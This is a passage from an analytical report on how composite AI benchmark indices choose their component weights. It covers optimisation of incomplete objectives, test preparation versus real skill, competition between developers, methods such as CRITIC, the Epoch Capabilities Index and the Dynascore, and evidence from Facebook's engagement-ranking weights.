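- the objective rises whenever an included attribute rises, and the optimiser pushes it as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles at all, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed capacity to raise an included attribute. This would increase the objective, so the process would not yet have settled.

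Improving the included attributes at the expense of the others isn't always bad for the designer, since the gains may be worth more than the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommender to show how the balance between gains and losses changes. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the recommender starts with 1 on each of those and 7 on each of the others, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

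| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but the total value rises only until all four attributes are equal, then falls and ends below where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, the value also rose, levelled off and then dropped, whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

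A second theorem gives two conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition usually holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to raise, the more of it there already is.

These theorems don't predict the next model release well. If the same training improves both a component and an omitted quality, lowering the omitted quality frees no capacity, and the proof fails. New chips and methods also keep increasing what developers can achieve, and customers give them reasons to care about more than one index. The recommender example still matters to a publisher because it shows that an incomplete score can help for a while and then do harm, even if the score itself doesn't change.

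Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies, one of which is to require the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain, provided that the objective values the included attributes correctly. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown. An index publisher could make a model ineligible if it did worse than its predecessor on a list of unscored tests, but this would protect only the qualities on the list.

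Another remedy is to update the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that add the most value per unit of capacity. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates. If the optimiser might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective, the safest plan in the model is to switch it off at once.

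The last remedy combines the other two. The designer includes the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of capacity, holds the other attributes constant, and repeats the process. If the shapes of the value function and the limits meet some further conditions, this leads to the best achievable state, while either of the other remedies alone guarantees only an improvement.

Adding every missing attribute to the objective wouldn't remove the problem, because the weights could still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers objectives that include everything people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. When the set of possible outcomes is bounded, an optimiser will at least end at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling. But if people place little value on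 one of these points, some objective that increases in every attribute will lead to it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it can still end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

The loss from using the wrong weights depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose that people value 2a + b and the index measures a + 2b. If a² + b² can't exceed 100, optimising the index gives people about 80% of the best achievable value. If instead a + b can't exceed 10, the developer puts everything into b, and people get 50%. In the second case a has a third of the weight in the index but gets no effort, because each extra unit of b always means giving up just one unit of a.

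Cross and colleagues show that such objectives exist, but say they haven't shown how likely these objectives are. Their result covers any objective that increases in every attribute, a much wider class than weighted sums. It means that including many components in an index doesn't remove the need to check how they trade off, though it gives a publisher no reason to expect disaster from slightly wrong weights.

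### Skills or test preparation

A developer can often raise a test result without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. Haupt and colleagues don't separate such gains from real improvement in their model, because they assign value to the results themselves. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can lead someone to improve the underlying ability.

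In one example, a student's grade combines a test and homework. The student has a fixed amount of effort to divide, and the teacher sees the marks but not the effort. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework mark only.

| Weight on the test | An hour of study adds | An hour of cheating adds | An hour of copying adds |
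|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The student cheats if only the test counts, and copies if the test has a weight of 20%. Studying is the best choice at any test weight between one third and two thirds, even though each mark on its own rewards dishonesty more than studying.

If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, no weights would get the student to study. The teacher sees only the marks, and half an hour of cheating plus half an hour of copying would add 1.5 points to each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce a given division of effort unless the agent could shift some of it to unwanted activities that produce better results. If any rule that rewards better results can induce that division, a weighted sum can too, and they give an efficient method for finding the weights.

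A publisher whose weights all seem to reward test preparation has to change the components, either to make preparation less effective or to add tests that only the real skill improves. Switching to another formula, such as a geometric mean, won't solve the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rule secret isn't a robust solution either, because people can infer the rule from its decisions and insiders gain an advantage.

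Their result is about one agent at a time, while an index applies the same weights to everyone. Suppose one student is better at cheating and gains 5 points an hour from it. That student will study only if the test weight is between 33% and 40%. Another student, who gains 5 points an hour from copying, will study only if it is between 60% and 67%, so no single weight gets both to study.

One reason to prefer a broad index is that improving a model's general capability raises many component scores at once, while preparing for one test affects only that test's share of the index. This advantage disappears if one trick works on all the tests, which is more likely when they share a format.

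### What competition changes

Haupt and colleagues extend their model to two identical developers competing for a prize, such as the attention and contracts that go to the top-ranked model. Each then chooses the same effort as before, multiplied by a constant:

**a\* = βC⁻¹A′v**

β is the difference between the winner's and the loser's prize, divided by 2√π (about 3.5), when the noise in the score has a variance of 1. A larger prize difference makes both developers work harder, but they divide their effort in the same way. If the index harms an omitted quality, doubling the difference doubles the harm. There also has to be enough noise relative to the prize, or the two may never settle on a stable choice.

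*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who invest in several capabilities, each with a public weight, to raise their average chance of beating a rival. If all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. Actual developers differ in what they are good at, but their models can still be similar if their methods are similar and the competition is stable.

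Developers can still specialise when each has a large enough advantage in some capability. In Raman and colleagues' example, two capabilities have equal weights, and each developer is four times as effective at one as at the other. Each invests only in its stronger capability because, even after diminishing returns, another unit there is worth twice as much as a first unit in the weaker one.

A heavily weighted component can still make models more alike when developers use very different methods. In another of their examples, two such developers produce almost the same balance of capabilities, with most of the output in the capability that has 65% of the weight.

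Raman and colleagues compare this theory with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing models. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They focus on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved more in categories where they were behind. A gap that was 10 points wider was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next releases.

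The models still had different strengths. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall level would suggest. These differences first grew and then shrank.

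The ratings therefore show that models have converged in overall performance but, so far, only partly in what each is good at. They don't show that the leaderboard caused either change. Developers may have caught up by learning each other's methods, and Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. LM Arena's ratings also come from votes, so they can't show how developers respond to fixed weights. But if overall performance converges while strengths remain different, the weights have more influence on which model ranks first, because a small change in them can reverse a narrow lead.

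Competition may also change the kind of work weaker developers do. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who divide their effort between creative work, which benefits more from expertise, and routine work, which raises anyone's result. Compared with someone working alone, weaker contestants in the model put too much effort into routine work, while the strongest don't. By contrast, competition can't change the mix of effort in Haupt and colleagues' contest between identical developers.

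Qiu and colleagues tested their ideas by using a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques, but the difference in routine techniques wasn't statistically significant. This fits their theory, but everyone in the sample was competing, so the comparison can't show how much routine work competition caused. It is also uncertain whether findings about individual contestants apply to AI companies.

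### What the models assume away

In Haupt and colleagues' main model, every index point is worth the same to the developer. But if a customer uses Tokedex to choose models with at least 50 points, the fiftieth point is worth far more than the forty-fifth. A developer just below such a threshold has reason to look for the quickest way to gain a point, even if a different project would raise the score more in the long run.

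The model allows for disappointing training runs, but it assumes that the developer knows the average effect of each activity and faces the same uncertainty whatever it works on. In practice, some projects are riskier or slower than others, and a company may prefer work it can check within days to work that might produce results in a year. This would favour components that respond quickly, even if they are no more improvable in the long run.

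Developers also face several indices and can often choose which results to advertise. Haupt and colleagues leave this problem open. A company that does badly on one index may promote another that suits its model better instead of changing the model. The first index's weights would then influence the company's work less than the formula predicts.

The hardest part in practice is estimating M. For the ten components of v5.0.1, M has 55 separate entries, counting each pair once. To predict how the weights will affect an omitted quality, the publisher must estimate ten more entries. Haupt and colleagues estimate improvability from small open models because the necessary data on leading models aren't public. The publisher can't estimate even the sign of the side effects on an omitted quality unless someone regularly tests for that quality.

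## Setting the weights

Few publishers have an estimate of M, so most choose their weights in other ways. Some weight all components equally, some ask experts or count how often people need each capability, and some calculate the weights from the results. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) starts from a warning in the OECD's handbook on composite indicators that assigning weights is essentially a value judgement, whatever the method. Statistics can't remove that judgement, because a publisher who calculates weights from the spread of the results has decided that spread is a good reason for a component to count.

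### Equal weights

The simplest rule, common in indices that compare countries, gives each of m components a weight of 1/m. The Social Progress Index averages twelve dimensions equally, and the Human Development Index takes an equally weighted geometric mean of three. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index uses equal weights for its four categories, but not for the tests within each category.

Readers can check an equally weighted score in a minute, and the publisher doesn't have to explain why coding deserves 27% and science 23%. If nobody knows which component matters more, unequal weights would suggest knowledge that the publisher doesn't have.

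But the weight each test gets depends on how the publisher divides the subject into categories. If Artificial Analysis merged Coding and Science into one category and gave the three remaining categories a third each, the combined weight of the coding and science tests would fall from 50% to 33%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the importance of either.

Equal weights also don't lead to equal effort, as the example with improvabilities of 4 and 1 showed. Haupt and colleagues estimated the cost of improving a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on thousands of multiple-choice questions from standard tests. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest method for half the questions, reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts, scored for correctness) for about a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. The questions that needed pretraining cost a median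 of 29 times as much to improve as those that fine-tuning could fix. With equal weights, a developer would therefore work mainly on the questions that respond to fine-tuning. The cost ratio could be quite different for leading models, which are far larger.

### Expert judgement

A publisher can ask experts in the field to divide 100 points among the components, discuss their differences and average the results. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for testing language models where each task has owners who decide which datasets count and how heavily.

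Experts who set weights can use information that isn't in the scores, such as how far to trust a forecast. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rate benchmarks instead of models. One component of their index combines a benchmark's current headroom with a projection of its headroom in 30 days. They used their own judgement to give the projection only 20% of the weight, because short-term projections are uncertain. When they tried other splits, every resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.99 with the original, so the choice of split barely affected the ranking.

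Experts often disagree, though. Haupt and colleagues had two people independently rank 24 kinds of work activity by their relevance to each of 28 test questions. On average, their top-five lists had only three or four activities in common. Relevance is a narrower question than value, so people asked to set weights might disagree more.

A single weight from an expert also mixes several opinions. An expert who gives a test 5% may think the skill is unimportant, the test is noisy or developers can't improve much further on it. If the publisher later reduces the noise by doubling the number of questions, only the expert who was worried about noise would want a higher weight. It is better to ask experts about each of these separately and write down the answers.

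### Frequency of use

Artificial Analysis publishes six capability indexes, each for one profession or field. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks, using a list of work activities modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The weights, in per cent, are:

| Capability | Finance & Accounting | Strategy & Ops | Legal | Healthcare & Medical | Engineering | Economics |
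|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Non-hallucination | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Business apps (AutomationBench-AA) | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning (HLE-Diamond) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Long documents | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Coding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
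| Science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

These weights let buyers compare models for their own field, which the general index can't do. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the index for strategy and operations but only 5% of the one for law, so a law firm can compare models without giving much weight to their skill at updating sales records. When the indexes came out in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led all six. Below it, the order varied considerably by field, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, The Decoder's news report on the launch. The order varied partly because of the weights and partly because each index also tests knowledge of its own field.

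How often a capability appears in tasks does not measure how much a failure costs. Suppose one capability appears in 20% of tasks and a failure costs $10, while another appears in 2% of tasks and a failure costs $1,000. Weighting by frequency would give the first capability ten times the weight of the second, while weighting by expected loss would reverse that ratio if both fail at the same rate. In the healthcare index, avoiding invented drug doses and interactions falls under non-hallucination, which has a weight of 10%, so a one-point gain in medical knowledge offsets a loss of two and a half points in non-hallucination. A hospital might well want non-hallucination to have the larger weight. Multiplying each frequency by an estimate of the cost of failure would fix this, but the publisher would need to find or guess those costs.

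O*NET also describes what people do at work now, which may differ from what they will hand over to an AI model. Like the general index, these indexes leave out price. When the strategy index launched, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, while their scores differed by 12 points.

### Spread and correlation

Some methods take the weights from the results. One of them, CRITIC, gives a component more weight if its scores are widely spread and if they have low correlations with the other components. In its usual form, it first calculates this for each component j:

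**cⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ)**

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of component j's normalised scores, and rⱼₖ is the correlation between components j and k. The weight of component j is cⱼ divided by the sum of the c values for all components.

In an example with three tests of equal spread, tests A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and C has no correlation with either. A and B each get c = 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and C gets 1 + 1 = 2, so the weights are 26%, 26% and 48%. This largely removes the double weight that overlapping tests get when each test counts for a third, and nobody has to argue about which test is more important.

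But C might be uncorrelated with the other tests because it is mostly noise, which CRITIC can't distinguish from an independent skill. In that case, nearly half of the index is now noise. CRITIC also gives zero weight to any component on which all models do equally well, even if users care about it most. For example, if every model on the list currently refuses to help with a fraud, a test of this gets no weight. Until the publisher recalculates the weights, a developer's model could start helping with the fraud without lowering its index score.

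The Benchmark Health Index scores 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much headroom they have and how many capable models report results on them. It uses CRITIC to weight these three components, which gave weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%, all close to a third. Applying equal weights to the published component scores would change the score of the top benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, only from 0.685 to 0.687. It would move BrowseComp from fourth place to third and SimpleQA from third to fifth. Zhu and colleagues report that their ranking held up better with CRITIC than with equal weights when they added noise or removed models at random. This favours CRITIC, but it doesn't show that the index measures the right thing.

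### Fitted weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no table of weights at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the statistical model behind it. The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that every AI model m has a single capability, C, and that every benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

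**score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))**

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the predicted score rises with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score 12%, and one with a capability of 2.5 should score 88%.

A computer starts with the same capability for every model and adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences in capability affect the predictions, so the publisher has to choose the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and adds Bayesian statistics to give each result a range of uncertainty.

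The curve sets the weights implicitly. A benchmark affects a model's estimated capability most where the curve is steep, around a score of 50%, and very little where it is flat. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, with equal slopes, an extra point on a benchmark where the fit predicts 50% changes the estimate more than eight times as much as an extra point where it predicts 97%. The weights therefore differ between models, and a benchmark's weight shrinks toward zero as models master it.

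This makes the ECI good at measuring progress over several years. GPT-2 and the latest models have no useful test in common, because GPT-2 would score zero on any test that challenges the latest models. But each shares tests with models in between, which lets the fit link them. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with another measure of progress, the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also found that leading models had improved about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. However, their method of detecting such accelerations isn't reliable on its own, because it falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

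The ECI's main weakness is that it assumes a single capability. In the paper, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Some benchmarks are also only weakly related to the overall score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation with the ECI of 0.90 and a low of 0.46. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty cannot represent.

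CRITIC and the ECI are both presented as data-driven, but they treat a test that is unlike all the others in opposite ways. CRITIC gives it a high weight because it adds new information. The ECI's model tends to give it a nearly flat slope, and so very little influence, because general capability doesn't predict its scores.

Fitting doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. Developers can also still train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and proprietary models look smaller than it is.

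### Observed trade-offs

Ma and colleagues wanted to rank language models on performance, speed, memory use, fairness, and robustness to typing errors and rewording. To put gigabytes and percentages on one scale, they used the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of another while staying equally satisfied. Nobody had asked users about these trade-offs, so they estimated the rate from the models that developers had built.

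They sort the models by performance and compare each one with the next. For each pair, they divide the difference in, say, memory saved by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate, AMRS, and the final score, called the Dynascore, is:

**Dynascore = Σ w_M · M / AMRS_M**

M is the model's result on one metric, and w_M is that metric's weight. If developers give up, on average, half a gigabyte for each point of accuracy, then saving one gigabyte is worth two points.

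The approach has an advantage over standardised scores when results are lopsided. T5 is an accurate model, but it uses so much memory that an average of standardised scores would rank it below a program that always gives the most common answer. The Dynascore ranks T5 well above that program.

Ma and colleagues chose default weights that give performance half the total and each of the other four metrics an eighth. Giving all five a fifth would have applied the estimated exchange rates unchanged, but they rejected this because it would favour useless models that are fast and small. With their weights, a point of performance offsets four times as much of any other metric as it would at the estimated rate. Even so, in the test of judging whether a text is positive or negative, a program that always gives the same answer scored 57.9, just ahead of FastText, a real but simple model, at 57.4. The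 program's performance was only 36, against 53 for FastText, but it counted as perfectly fair and robust because its answer never changes.

One unusual pair of models can also distort the exchange rate between performance and memory. In the results for judging whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT and T5 differ by 0.13 points in performance and 8.44 gigabytes in memory, or about 65 gigabytes per point. The other five ratios are all below three. Including that pair raises the average from 1.4 to about 12, so memory counts for roughly an eighth of what it otherwise would.

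More fundamentally, these ratios describe what developers managed to build, which may have little to do with what users would accept. If a new technique saved memory without hurting performance, users would care about memory as much as before, but the estimated exchange rate would change. The estimate also changes whenever someone adds a model. Ma and colleagues call their rates a starting point and let users adjust the weights.

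### Weights set by the user

The OECD's Better Life Index lets its users set all the weights. It has eleven dimensions, including income, health, safety and work-life balance, and visitors to the website give each a weight from 0 to 5. The site then ranks the countries by the weighted average.

Letting users set the weights suits people making a personal decision. A retired person can set jobs to zero, and nobody has to agree on how much income matters compared with clean air. It is a poor way to decide which country is best. Lorenz and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the weights that would rank each country as high as possible in the 2014 data, and found that 19 of the 36 could come first. Poland, which was 26th with equal weights, comes first if safety gets 4, education gets 2 and everything else gets 0. Spain rises from 21st to first with weights of 5 on health and 4 on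 work-life balance.

Changing the weights can only improve a country's rank so much. Mexico can rise from 35th to seventh because it does well on life satisfaction, but Chile, which is relatively weak on every dimension, can't get above 21st. The program also used only about three dimensions per country on average, which fits poorly with the idea that a good life has many parts. A minimum weight for every dimension would rule out the most extreme choices.

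Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a country could advertise to people whose priorities match the weights that rank it highest. An AI company could do the same with an adjustable index, truthfully claiming to be first under weights that few buyers share. However, an adjustable index gives developers no single total to aim at. The pressure on them depends on the weights their customers choose, which the publisher can learn only by collecting the settings.

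### Allowing for the developer's response

None of these methods takes into account what developers will do once they see the weights. Haupt and colleagues derive weights that do. They add up everything that the index causes, using the improvability matrix M from the model of the developer's effort:

**surplus = w′Mv − ½v′Mv − ½r·v′Σv**

The first term is the value of the gains to society, where w lists the value of a point on each component. The second is the cost of the developer's effort. The third is the cost of risk: Σ here stands for the variances and covariances of the noise in the results, and r for how much the developer dislikes uncertainty. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0, so the best weights are:

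**v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw**

With a single component of improvability x and noise variance s, the best weight is v\* = xw/(x + rs). Without noise, it equals the social value w, however easy or hard the component is to improve. Noise reduces the weight, especially for components that are hard to improve, because the developer takes on the risk for little progress.

In the earlier example with improvabilities of 4 and 1, suppose that both components have a social value of 0.5 and that r times the noise variance is 1 for each. The best weights are 4 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.4 and 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

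| Weights | Gains on the two components | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the social values) | 2 and 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (equal gains) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 and 0.25 (best) | 1.6 and 0.25 | 0.46 |

In this example, a publisher who sees developers neglecting the harder component would destroy most of the surplus by raising its weight until both components improve equally. Each point on the harder component takes more effort than a point on the easier one but is worth no more to society.

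### Strength and share

The best weights in this example add up to 0.65, while the weights in a published index usually add up to 1. In the formula, v combines a component's share of the index, which the publisher sets, with the strength of the incentive, which is how much the developer gains from each index point. That strength depends on how many customers and investors rely on the score and how many bonuses are tied to it.

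If an index point is worth 0.65 to the developer, the publisher gets the best result by giving the easier component 62% of the weight and the other 38%. If a point is worth 1, the best shares are 50% each. If it is worth 2, the easier component should get only 39%, because the developer would otherwise put far too much effort into it. Even with these shares, the surplus is −0.84, so everyone together would be better off without the index. Scaling the best weights up to total 100% can therefore give the wrong shares if the publisher ignores how much depends on the score.

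In Haupt and colleagues' contest between two developers, the publisher can't control strength, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change who wins.

Strength matters most when the index can't include something valuable. In the earlier example, work on a measured quality competes with work on an unmeasured one, and M = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. Both qualities have a social value of 1, and there is no noise.

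| What the developer is paid for | Gains (measured, unmeasured) | Value of the gains | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities, at a strength of 1 each | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the measured one, at a strength of 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the measured one, at a strength of 0.5 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At full strength, the damage to the unmeasured quality and the effort required cancel out the entire gain in the measured quality. Without a way to measure the unmeasured quality, the publisher does best here at half strength. If the unmeasured quality were worth 2 instead of 1, the best strength would be zero. If the same work improved both qualities, with side effects of +1 instead of −1, the best strength would be 1.5, because rewarding the measured quality would also improve the other.

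Half strength means that people rely less on the score, not that a component's weight is 50%. A government department could, for example, let the index decide 10% of the points in a tender instead of 40%, or the publisher could print the component results without a total, so that developers have no overall first place to advertise. The index in the last two rows has only one component, with a weight of 100% in both. Cutting that weight to 50% would give the other half to another component, which the developer would then also pursue.

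Nobody has yet calculated v\* for a leading AI index. Haupt and colleagues estimate value, improvability and noise separately and leave the choice of r to later work. They measure value with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over and where they want people to stay involved. By this measure, every mathematics question they compared was worse than at least one general-knowledge question on both counts. They acknowledge that the survey leaves out consumers, companies, students and scientists. A publisher who surveyed scientists might get a very different w.

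The estimates are still useful for rough adjustments. Haupt and colleagues compared eight training runs of the same small model, each with a different random starting point. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, were about three times as noisy as those on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A publisher who valued the two tests equally and found them equally improvable would have reason to give HellaSwag less weight.

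### Choosing a method for a purpose

For a public ranking, fixed weights based on a stated judgement are usually best, and equal weights are a reasonable choice if the categories are sensible. CRITIC, the Dynascore and the ECI all recalculate when new results arrive, so adding a model can reverse the order of two others that haven't changed. This is awkward if a contract or a bonus depends on which model ranks higher.

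A fitted index tracks progress over years better than any fixed set of tests, because models soon master the tests and the index can add harder ones without starting a new series. The publisher should not read too much into a specialised model's position. Epoch AI also recalculates capability using tests from a single field, but its *Domain-specific ECI* says these versions can't show long-term trends.

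A buyer needs weights that reflect their own work. Frequency of use is a good default, as long as the buyer gives extra weight to rare but expensive failures and checks the price separately. A company that knows its own mix of tasks can set its own weights and ignore everyone else's.

Weights are hardest to set when the index is meant to steer development, because the right weights depend on how developers respond. Without reliable estimates of M, a publisher can start from the value of each component and reduce the weight of those that are noisy and hard to improve. If the index omits an important quality that work on the components is likely to harm, the publisher should measure that quality before refining the weights, and as little as possible should depend on the score until then.

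## Evidence from AI products and AI companies

Facebook's ranking of posts, a yearly index of AI companies' transparency, and the checklists that researchers use to train medical chatbots all combine many measures into one score with fixed weights. The evidence on how people, companies and models responded comes from controlled experiments for the checklists, a public record of disclosures for the transparency index, and mostly leaked memos for Facebook.

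### Facebook's points for interactions

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed by the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) they were likely to lead to. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced on the company's behalf that it would favour posts that start conversations. Facebook didn't publish the weights. Journalists reported them in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress. A CNN report, Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

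| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, list an RSVP at 30 points but otherwise agree. A comment of about five different words counted as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A short comment from a stranger, whether friendly or abusive, therefore earned nine points, the same as nine likes at the full rate.

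Facebook built this scale in little more than a month. Its researchers surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what would get them to post more. The company was worried about activity because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Many respondents said they cared little about having their posts reshared, but a plain reshare still got five times the points of a like.

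The new ranking slowed the fall in comments and, in most tests, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users also found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

Publishers and political parties didn't know the weights, but they could see which of their posts did well. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a post listing things that white people are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to spread. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

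Stars and Stripes (2021) describes a research trip to the European Union on which Facebook employees heard similar complaints from politicians. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Several parties said that engagement with their positive posts and their posts about policy had fallen sharply. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users also said that the quality of their feeds had declined.

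The Polish estimate is the most direct evidence of redirected effort, because the people who wrote the posts gave the ranking as their reason. But it comes from one unnamed political party describing its own behaviour, and a party that posts attacks has a motive to blame Facebook for them. BuzzFeed also had an interest in the outcome, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018.

Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society. That figure covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so the effect of the ranking can't be separated from that of the political crisis. In a more useful analysis from November 2018, Facebook found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular sites. Publishers therefore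 profited from anger, whether or not they set out to provoke it.

### Cutting the weight of anger

Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction from five points in 2017 to four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero in September of that year, according to Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021). Facebook's data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

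In a 2020 document, Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points for each angry or love reaction and one for each like, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. An analyst looking only at these totals might have kept the weight unchanged because anger accounted for less than 2% of the points, but its effect was concentrated on the posts that made people angry.

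After the cut to zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the reductions were. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes Facebook made that autumn, such as raising "love" and "sad" to two points and no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. The finding also covers only what the feed showed people, not whether publishers and parties began to write different posts.

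Facebook had more trouble changing another part of the formula, which favoured posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening it for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. In an undated internal proposal, employees suggested removing it for all posts, because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in high-risk countries. When staff asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2020 to extend the change, he was open to a test but, according to an employee's memo, made any launch depend on the effect on MSI, the score being corrected: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

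Facebook's penalties for posts it considered harmful didn't always work, because a post's ranking score had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. If Facebook halved a score of a billion, the post would still appear at the top of the feed.

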